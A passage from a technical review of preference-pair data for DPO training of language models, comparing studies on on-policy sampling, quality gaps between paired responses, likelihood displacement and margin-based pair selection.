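Suppose the developer instead pairs the policy's own two loops, and training raises the odds of the correct one tenfold. The margin is only 0.23 and the loss is still 0.58, but the success rate reaches 94%.

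The example treats each program as unrelated to the others. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns about sorted lists may also affect loops. An outside mistake also matters less if the chosen program is the policy's own correct loop, since raising that program's probability helps whatever it is paired with.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only what the policy writes, so its accuracy on other models' responses matters less. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They varied the share of prompts with pairs of Pythia's own responses and used UltraFeedback pairs for the rest. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labeled all the pairs.

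| Share of own pairs | Accuracy on own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The reward model trained only on outside pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on Pythia's own responses. Using pairs of Pythia's own responses for three-quarters of the prompts gave nearly the full benefit of using them for every prompt, and accuracy on UltraFeedback was ten points higher. The best accuracy on Pythia's own responses was only 66%, as one might expect if many of those pairs were close in quality.

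The last column shows the variance of a reward model's scores for Pythia's responses to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when this variance is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. To test this, they squeezed ArmoRM's perfectly accurate scores together until the variance was 0.11, and Pythia improved more slowly than it did with the less accurate reward models. Training a reward model on pairs of Pythia's own responses therefore helped both by improving its ranking and by spreading out its scores. But the experiment treated ArmoRM's judgments as correct, so the results leave out the errors that human judges would make on close pairs.

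### How fresh samples become more informative

If an unusually good kind of answer makes up 1% of a policy's responses, only about 2% of its response pairs will contain one. If a first round of training raises the share to 10%, 19% of the next round's pairs will contain one, whereas a fixed dataset stays at 2%.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* turns this into a theorem. It defines a number $C$ that is larger the more poorly the sampled responses cover the differences that matter to the ideal policy. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

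$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(starting policy only)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad C\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{(fresh samples each round)}$$

For an error of 0.01, the two figures are $10{,}000\,C$ and $4.6\,C$, ignoring constants. The first is a worst case that no method can avoid. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy has a simple mathematical form, and that each batch is large enough to improve the policy. The paper also introduces a sampler that adds comparisons planned before training and provably converges in two rounds. So sampling from the current policy is convenient, but there are other ways to get good coverage.

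### The first controlled comparisons

Two projects from 2024 tested whether on-policy sampling helps when everything else stays the same. In one of them, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. The offline and online versions started with the same labeled pairs. The offline version trained on them directly, while the online version used them to train a preference model, which then judged fresh samples from the policy. On four tasks, the online version generally did better at the same distance from the starting model.

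To find out why online training does better than offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four tasks, this worked little better than training on the original offline pairs. The shuffled set contained the same comparisons as the online run, so coverage alone cannot explain the online advantage. To get that advantage, the policy also had to train on pairs soon after they were generated, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

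In another experiment, the finished online policy wrote both responses in each training pair. These responses were much better than anything the starting model could write, but the policy trained on them improved only slightly.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of resampling responses during training depends on how often the starting model already writes good ones. Frequent resampling led to faster progress and better results when the reward favored the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. It made little difference when the reward favored responses of average length. When they trained Pythia-1.4B with a reward model that imitated human preferences, fresher samples again led to higher rewards.

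### Tests on larger models

Those experiments mainly used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, though some runs used larger ones. More recent work mostly agrees with their results. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reports that on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO in its experiments. Shen and colleagues also got better results from Mistral's own responses than from UltraFeedback's.

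*CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on its own outputs, then repeated the procedure with outputs from aya-3B. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own outputs, but with aya-3B's the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes this difference to the source of the data rather than their quality. That is plausible, but aya-3B is a smaller model and may have written worse responses.

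Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, varied the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model, on mathematics problems. When the model supplied its own responses, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight. Chosen responses from outside the model were the dataset's reference solutions, and rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 later gave the trained model full marks.

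| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Rejected responses from outside the 13B model harmed it even when the chosen responses were its own. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO quickly drives the probability of an already unlikely rejected response towards zero. The push to raise the chosen response's probability then fades, and that probability can fall too, because the two responses share many tokens. The freed probability goes to text in neither response.

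The 33B model is a partial exception, since pairs written entirely by others worked nearly as well as its own. Cai and colleagues also found contrary results for code. Their student models learned more from failed programs that the students were unlikely to write, though the students had already been fine-tuned on programs like the chosen ones.

### *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than either the gap or the source of the pairs. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

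$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. The policy then learns to match that distribution exactly but not to improve on it, which the paper treats as a general limit on DPO.

At the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, however, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. If a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, its probability is multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. The limit is therefore looser than it first appears, and the policy can go well beyond the chosen responses, as Geng and colleagues' model did with bold headings.

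The formula may also explain why Tang and colleagues gained so little from pairs of excellent responses. When one strong model writes both responses, whatever makes them good appears in both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and largely cancels.

According to a second theorem, DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response is absent from the data. This cannot be exactly true of a real model, because responses share parameters and their probabilities must sum to one. In practice, the theorem means that DPO cannot directly promote a response that is missing from the data.

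#### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

The paper cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024) that paired the best of several samples with either the worst sample or a random one from the rest. The two methods performed similarly on several tasks. In the normal model from earlier sections, with eight samples, the best sample beats the worst by 2.85$s$ on average and a random other sample by 1.63$s$, so a much narrower gap had little effect on performance.

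The paper's own experiments used the same 8B Tulu 3 model as Geng and colleagues. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Before DPO, the Tulu model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
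| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered performance by 2.9 points, while using the fourth-best response as the chosen one lowered it by 10.7. Both changes narrow the score margin between the two responses, so a further test varied only the margin. With the chosen responses kept the same, widening the average margin from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. Improving the chosen responses while holding the margin at about 3.5 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%.

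The same reward model supplied both the margins and the labels, so these results don't account for labelling errors, which would probably make small margins more harmful in practice.

#### When on-policy data helped

The paper also considers keeping a fixed set of good chosen responses and sampling every rejected response from the current policy. It proves that, for small $\beta$, this is almost the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Lowering each response's probability in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no overall effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. In the experiment, DPO with these pairs reached 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning reached 35.8%.

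In an ordinary pair sampled from the same policy, a judge decides which response to reject. The judge rejects bad responses more often than it chooses them, so their effects on training do not cancel out. On-policy sampling therefore needs a judge that can tell the two responses apart at least some of the time, which is harder when many pairs are near-ties.

Adding on-policy responses to existing pairs helped most when the chosen responses were good. In that case, a 10% share of on-policy responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

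### When outside pairs worked better

A weak policy may produce few good responses to choose from. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses in each round. The same preference model, PairRM, labeled both kinds of responses. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

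| Model | Before | Outside pairs | Own pairs | Outside, then outside | Outside, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama learned more from its own responses than from outside pairs in both rounds. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from outside pairs in the first round, but after that its own responses worked much better. Phi-2 got slightly worse whenever it trained on its own responses, except in a second round that followed a first round also trained on them.

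Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages of training, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones close to what it already writes. Another explanation is that the best of a weak model's samples are still poor. This would fit the finding that on-policy data helped little when the chosen responses were bad. It is also compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples were most useful when good responses were rare, because their policies sampled repeatedly as they improved and could reach those responses in small steps. A single round gives a weak model little chance to do so.

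### Oscillation and collapse

Repeated on-policy training carries another risk, because the policy shapes the data that shape the next policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this loop for IPO and finds similar behavior for DPO. If $P$ holds the probability that each response beats each other one, a round changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\eta P\mu_t},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

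The term $P\mu_t$ is each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. Three settings control the loop:

- $\lambda$ is the share of samples from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$.
- $\alpha$ is how far the reference model follows the policy, from not at all (0) to completely (1).
- $\eta$ is the strength of each update. The paper calls it $\beta$, but unlike DPO's $\beta$, a larger value means a bigger change.

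Suppose judges prefer funny goldfish poems to well-crafted ones, well-crafted ones to short ones, and short ones to funny ones, each time with probability $\tfrac12+a$. If the policy writes mostly well-crafted poems, funny ones win most comparisons and take over, after which short ones start to win. With equal starting shares in the reference model and the fixed source, the policy keeps circling instead of settling if

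$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

If each favorite wins 70% of the time, $a$ is 0.2. With fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference model, oscillation starts when $\eta$ exceeds 8.7. An update that strong multiplies the probability of a response with a 70% win rate by nearly six, relative to one with a 50% win rate. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the threshold drops to 3.8, and with $\alpha$ at 1, any update causes oscillation. Taking half the samples from the fixed source doubles the first two thresholds.

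When preferences fit a consistent order, the policy concentrates on the top response instead. The concentration increases as $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows, and is complete in the long run if $\alpha$ is 1. This would also make most of the next round's comparisons uninformative. If one response makes up 95% of the policy's output, at least 90% of same-policy pairs contain that response twice.

The evidence for these effects comes from simulations, not from training language models. The researchers used ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer to build preferences among sets of four responses. The preferences were cyclic in 118 sets and consistently ordered in 4,924. Each pair of responses was compared on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, so some of the cycles may come from switching criteria. The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds, whereas Llama 3 had six. The practical advice to keep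 some outside data, make smaller updates, and prevent the reference model from following the policy completely is still reasonable.

### On-policy pairs need not be close

Whether a pair is on-policy depends on who wrote the responses, while the quality gap depends on how different they are in quality. Developers can combine these properties in any way:

| | Usually a small gap | Usually a wide gap |
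|---|---|---|
| Current policy | First two samples | Best and worst of eight samples |
| Other models | Two samples from one strong model | Qwen3 32B's response over Qwen3 0.6B's |

Comparing the first two samples from a policy with a strong and a weak outside model changes both properties at once, so the result cannot show which one mattered. Tang and colleagues came closest to separating them. They compared the following sources of offline pairs, all labeled by the same preference model:

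- The finished online policy wrote both responses. These were far from the starting model and probably close in quality.
- A policy from early in the online run wrote one response and the finished policy the other. These were also far from the starting model, but probably further apart in quality.
- The starting model wrote one response and the early policy the other.
- The original dataset supplied both responses. The starting model had been fine-tuned on these, so they resembled its own.

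Including at least one response from the starting model helped, but widening the contrast between two unfamiliar responses did not. The original pairs, with less contrast, did about as well as the pairs that matched the starting model against the early policy, and which did better depended on the task. The researchers inferred the contrast from how long each policy had trained, so the actual gaps are uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues also got large gains from widely separated outside responses, so a wide gap can be useful in off-policy data.

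Much of the evidence for on-policy training, including the results from Yan and colleagues and from Shen and colleagues, comes from pairs selected to be far apart. This evidence supports training on a policy's own responses, but gives little reason to keep the near-ties among them.

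## Training experiments with small-gap and large-gap pairs

Training experiments have reached conflicting conclusions about whether small, medium or large gaps between paired responses work best. This is partly because of how DPO uses each pair to update the policy.

### The weight DPO gives a pair

During training, each pair moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

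$\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so the expression in brackets points towards making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ from the first section starts at 0.5 for every pair because every DPO margin starts at zero. A wrongly labelled near-tie therefore starts with the same weight as a correctly labelled pair with an obvious winner.

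In some forms of iterative DPO, all the margins return to zero at the start of each round because the latest policy becomes the new reference model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who use this method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the difference between two responses' ratings therefore has no effect on the initial weights.

Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs with a quality gap of 0.5 and gets about 62 right and 38 wrong. If all the pairs push the policy along the same line, the wrong labels cancel 38 of the right ones, leaving the net effect of 24 correct labels. With a gap of 2, the judge gets 88 right and 12 wrong, which leaves 76. The small-gap pairs therefore have about a third of the effect for the same amount of labeling and training.

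The weights then change as the policy learns. Once the DPO margin on the pairs with a gap of 2 reaches 2, each correct label has a weight of 0.12 and each wrong one 0.88. The 88 correct labels then have the same total weight as the 12 wrong ones, so their updates cancel and training stops with the DPO margin equal to the quality gap, as it should. But this happens only if the policy treats the 100 pairs alike. Most datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can learn each label separately, including the wrong ones.

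A small $\beta$ keeps the pairs' weights nearly equal for longer. Several of the experiments below set $\beta$ to 0.01, so a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 only after the ratio between the two responses' probabilities grows by a factor of about $10^{17}$. In responses of a few hundred tokens, this takes only a modest change to each token's probability.

### Likelihood displacement

If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly in the bracketed expression. For the programs with `best = numbers[0]` and `best = 0`, training therefore acts only from the point where they diverge. Both probabilities can fall from there on, as noted in the first section.

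Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The experiments used one prompt per training run and one-word answers to show that long responses and large datasets are not the cause. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

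| Model | Preference | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |

The chosen word lost probability in every case, but words of the opposite meaning gained only when the two options meant much the same.

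The explanation lies in the model's last step, which scores each word by multiplying a list of numbers for the context by a list of numbers for the word. Suppose that one number matters here, namely how negative a word is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the context in the direction $2-3=-1$, towards less negative words. The scores then change in proportion to −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the label demands, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also adjusts the words' own numbers, which this sketch leaves out.)

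For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations:

$$\text{CHES}=h_w\cdot h_l-\lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ is the sum of the context lists at every token of the chosen response, and $h_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. Pairs with higher scores tend to lower the chosen response's probability more. In the paper's experiments, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared tokens or on other comparisons of the same representations did not.

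In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss.

Displacement can occur even when the label is correct. The correct and incorrect proofs from an earlier section could cause it because they are similar, despite their wide quality gap, while a limerick and a sonnet of equal merit might not. Displacement is therefore a reason to be wary of similar responses, and only indirectly a reason to avoid pairs of nearly equal quality.

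### Evidence against close pairs

Pang and colleagues divided the pairs in UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' scores, drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval was lower when the score differences were smaller, with or without the adjustment for length. With the smallest differences, the loss also fell more slowly and the model learned to order fewer pairs as labelled.

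They also trained the models on 2,000 pairs with identical scores, for which the label is arbitrary. Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses had high scores and to 2.9% when both had low scores. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with high-scoring pairs and to 3.3% with low-scoring pairs. These changes are small, and their mixed directions are about what one would expect from arbitrary labels.

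Pang and colleagues blame likelihood displacement for the poor results with pairs whose scores are close, but their tests give this little support. Filtering UltraFeedback by the CHES score lowered the win rate from 9.4% to 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs, and to 6.2% when they kept half. Three modified losses meant to limit displacement scored between 4.3% and 4.6%. According to a separate model that compares texts, responses in pairs with narrow score margins also tended to differ more in meaning than those in pairs with wide margins. Pang and colleagues suspect a fault in that model, though equally rated responses need not resemble each other. Unreliable labels are a simpler explanation for the results of the group with the closest scores.

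Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, offer a third explanation, that some pairs are too hard for the model. They define difficulty by a policy's loss on held-out pairs rather than by scores. They train the policy with DPO on half of the dataset and measure its loss on each pair in the other half, then repeat this with different splits and average the results. A loss of 0.69 means that the policy rates the two responses equally, and a higher loss means that it rates the rejected response higher.

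This ranking reflects a stable learning order. Each of four models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across ten runs with different training data, and pairs learned later had higher loss (a correlation of about 0.93). Removing the hardest half of UltraFeedback gave much better policies, as the table of length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval shows.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
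|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| All pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All pairs, with labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Training on the easy half worked about as well with the pairs shuffled as with them sorted from easy to hard. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch fixed the poor results from training on the hard pairs.

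Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main problem, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset did not help. But reversal helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If 35% are wrong, reversing all the labels makes 65% wrong. Near-ties have error rates of up to 50%, so the hard group could consist entirely of near-ties and this test would not reveal it. Having a reward model correct individual labels is a fairer test. It brought only small gains, but reward models are least reliable on close pairs.

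Their best evidence that a model's capacity limits what it can learn comes from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. On the smaller dataset, the 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14B model on the easiest 81%. A large model may be able to learn distinctions that a small one cannot. It may also be better at recognising wrong labels, which would place the mislabelled pairs at the very end of the difficulty ranking and leave more usable pairs before them.

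The size of the benefit is also uncertain. When Pang and colleagues repeated the method with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised Llama's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but length-adjusted win rates fell from 9.4% to 8.9% for Llama and from 5.1% to 3.9% for Mistral. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

### Supervised training on the closest pairs

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, a method that trains on the narrow-margin pairs that others discard. It applies DPO first to the pairs with the widest score margins, then to progressively narrower ones. When the margin reaches 0.5, it switches to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen response more likely and ignores the rejected one.

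MixDPO, which uses supervised training on the close pairs and DPO on the rest, raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% with DPO on all pairs to 14.4%, and its raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. Supervised training on the close pairs also gave a better length-adjusted result than dropping them. On Arena-Hard, however, the Llama model scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO.

The switch from DPO to supervised training makes sense as a response to unreliable labels. If the judge picks the slightly worse of two goldfish poems, supervised training teaches the policy to write a slightly worse poem, which does almost no harm if both are good. DPO would teach it to avoid whatever made the better poem better. Supervised training also cannot cause likelihood displacement, because it only raises the probability of the response it trains on.

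The drawback of this method is that the policy no longer learns anything from the comparison in close pairs. MixDPO's success therefore shows that the responses in these pairs can be useful, but gives little information about whether their labels are useful. Losses that allow for ties are another way to handle close pairs, and they keep the comparison.

The method also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 1 cut the length-adjusted win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut the rate to 3.8%, about where the model started. Supervised training on every chosen response in UltraFeedback left Llama at 0.3%. Many of these responses come from older, weaker models, so imitating them in bulk does harm. It is unclear why the 7,387 closest pairs should be an exception. A short supervised phase may mainly shorten the answers that DPO has made too long, which would fit Pang and colleagues'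 observation that it counteracts overlong responses.

### Selecting pairs with a small DPO margin

Research on annotation costs produced an early argument for small margins. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied which pairs a developer should pay to have labelled in iterative DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then used it to generate eight responses to each new prompt. For each prompt, they selected one of the 28 possible pairs based on the size of its DPO margin. A reward model, PairRM, labelled the selected pairs in place of a human annotator.

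Pairs with the smallest DPO margins produced better policies than random pairs, and pairs with the largest margins produced worse ones. Selecting pairs across the whole set of prompts instead of within each prompt gave the same order. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, the policy kept improving with the smallest-margin pairs, whereas with random pairs it improved at first and then declined. PairRM was also used to evaluate the results, which could have favoured policies that exploit its quirks, but evaluation with GPT-4 gave similar results.

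This only appears to contradict Pang and colleagues, because a small DPO margin is a poor indicator of a small quality gap. It means only that training has not yet changed the policy's relative preference between the two responses. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with PairRM on 54% to 55% of the pairs with small margins, and on only 61% to 63% of those with large ones. Since the agreement was so weak, the selected pairs probably had quality gaps not much narrower than those of random pairs.

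One possible explanation for the poor results with large margins is the way DPO weights pairs. Yang and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, so the margins were not zero when a new round began. If every selected pair has a DPO margin of 2 or −2 and the policy orders 63% of the pairs as labeled, those pairs each have a weight of 0.12 and the rest 0.88. The misordered pairs then supply about 80% of the total weight, so training mostly reverses orderings that the policy already strongly favors. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that the policy overfits to pairs it is confident about.

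They also tested how to divide a fixed number of prompts among the three rounds. GPT-4 preferred the final policy's answers to GPT-4's own reference answers 13.5% of the time when most of the prompts came early, 13.1% when each round had an equal share, and 12.1% when most came late. The differences are small, but using more prompts early seems sensible because a better policy then generates the later pairs.

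### Evidence for moderate margins

In *AIR*, He and colleagues compared three ranges of score margin between paired responses, using the same number of pairs for each. Seventeen models supplied the responses, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each one from 0 to 9. They then trained an 8B Tulu 3 model on the pairs with DPO. Margins of 2 or 3 gave the highest benchmark average, 1.3 points above a margin of 1 and 5.4 points above margins of 4 or more. The pattern was the same when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the responses.

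This result is surprising because Melikidze and colleagues got their best policies from widely separated responses, using another 8B Tulu 3 model. On a scale that stops at 9, a margin of 4 or more means the rejected response scored 5 or less, while a margin of 1 can pair a 9 with an 8. The groups may therefore have differed in which prompts and models they drew on, and that difference, rather than the margin, may have caused the worse results.

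Absolute quality had a larger effect. Among pairs with similar margins, those whose chosen response scored 8 or more gave results 9.4 points better than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When He and colleagues applied their recommendations one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, moderate margins improved results by 0.5 points, high scores by 1.4, mixed sources by 0.7, and prompt selection by 1.1.

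Mixed-source pairs have one response from the policy and one from another model. With margins again similar, training on these pairs scored 1.4 points higher than training on pairs from other models alone and 2.6 points higher than training on pairs from the policy alone. Results were worse when the winner always came from the same source. The average over three benchmarks was 29.4 when either response could win, 23.4 when the policy's response always won, and 15.9 when it always lost, which is below the starting model's 16.9. As with the single pairs of models that Curci and colleagues studied, the policy can learn to recognise the source instead of the quality. When its own response always loses, it also learns to avoid its own writing.

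The recommendation is to choose prompts on which different models get similar scores. He and colleagues had five models answer each prompt and found that prompts with a score variance of 1.5 or less worked best. Such prompts can still provide pairs with a clear gap. For example, scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 meet the condition and include a pair three points apart. The recommendation seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues, who preferred prompts with high variance, but they measured how decisively a policy's own responses beat one another. High variance between different models may just mean that one model misunderstood the prompt.

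Tsai and colleagues provide weaker support for medium gaps. They tested Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice is a form of iterative DPO. In each round, the policy (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) wrote five responses to a prompt and GPT-4o added a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. Any response rated 5 or higher could serve as the chosen one. The table shows the results as they raised the minimum rating gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The win rates are against GPT-4o, adjusted for length.

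| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

A margin of 3 performed best, but it beat the worst setting by only 2.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard error of an unadjusted win rate in this study is up to 1.9 points, so the results don't reliably show that performance peaks at a margin of 3.

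In the last row, with a minimum margin of 5, the policy learned from 1.2% as many pairs as with a margin of 1 and did no worse. Either the additional 147,000 pairs added almost nothing, or some of them helped and the closer pairs did enough harm to cancel the gain. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because the margin and the number of pairs changed together. The chosen responses had an average rating of 5.8 to 6.0 in every row, which may be why the results differ so little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also found that the margin had little effect when the chosen responses stayed the same.

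### What high-agreement comparisons leave out

None of these policy experiments used human labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) did use them in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they studied reward models. From Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, they took comparisons of Reddit summaries that several people had judged. In one comparison, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, two summaries of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each.

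The experiment used four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate mixture and a random sample. A 13B model trained on each set then scored news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities. The table shows how well the model's ranking matched the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

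| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on the easiest comparisons was good at recognising factual consistency but weaker on coherence (how well a summary is organised) and relevance (whether it selects the important content). These two qualities are harder to judge, and people disagree about them more. If a developer keeps only unanimous comparisons, such qualities decide the outcome in few of the training examples.

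The mixture also gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and a small summarisation model trained with that reward model produced the summaries closest to human-written ones. The set with the lowest agreement gave the worst results for both models. Hard comparisons seem to help when mixed with easier ones, but a model learns very little from hard comparisons alone.

Some caution is necessary, because the mixture and the random sample had similar levels of agreement but scored 0.35 and 0.69 on factual consistency. With only 2,000 comparisons per set, the particular examples chosen evidently affect the scores a good deal. Averaged over the four qualities, the random sample scored highest (0.63), while the highest-agreement set and the mixture both scored 0.57.

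### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiment in each study.

| Study | What defines a close or difficult pair | Source of labels | Number of pairs fixed? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Similar scores from a model | The same scores | Yes | Widest margins |
| Gao and colleagues | High DPO loss on held-out pairs | Existing dataset | No | Easiest 50–60% |
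| Yang and colleagues | Small DPO margin before labelling | A separate reward model | Yes | Smallest margins |
| He and colleagues | Similar scores from a model | The same scores | Yes | Margins of 2–3 out of 9 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Similar ratings from GPT-4o | The same ratings | No | No clear difference |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Disagreement between people | People | Yes | A mixture |

All of them trained policies except Gooding and Mansoor, whose main experiment trained reward models.

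Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "margin" for different quantities. Take the two programs that differ only in their second line. Their quality gap is wide, so a good scorer would give them very different scores, but the DPO margin may be close to zero because the policy has not learned to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues would send this pair for labelling, while Pang and colleagues would count it as easy, and both could be right.

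Gao and colleagues' results are also compatible with Yang and colleagues'. A pair with a DPO margin near zero has a loss near 0.69, whichever response is labeled better. The highest losses come from pairs with large negative margins, where the policy strongly favors the response labeled worse, and selecting pairs with margins near zero excludes those too. If the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiment agreed with 70% of the labels, the hardest half would consist of the 30% of pairs on which they disagreed with the label and the 20% on which they agreed most weakly.

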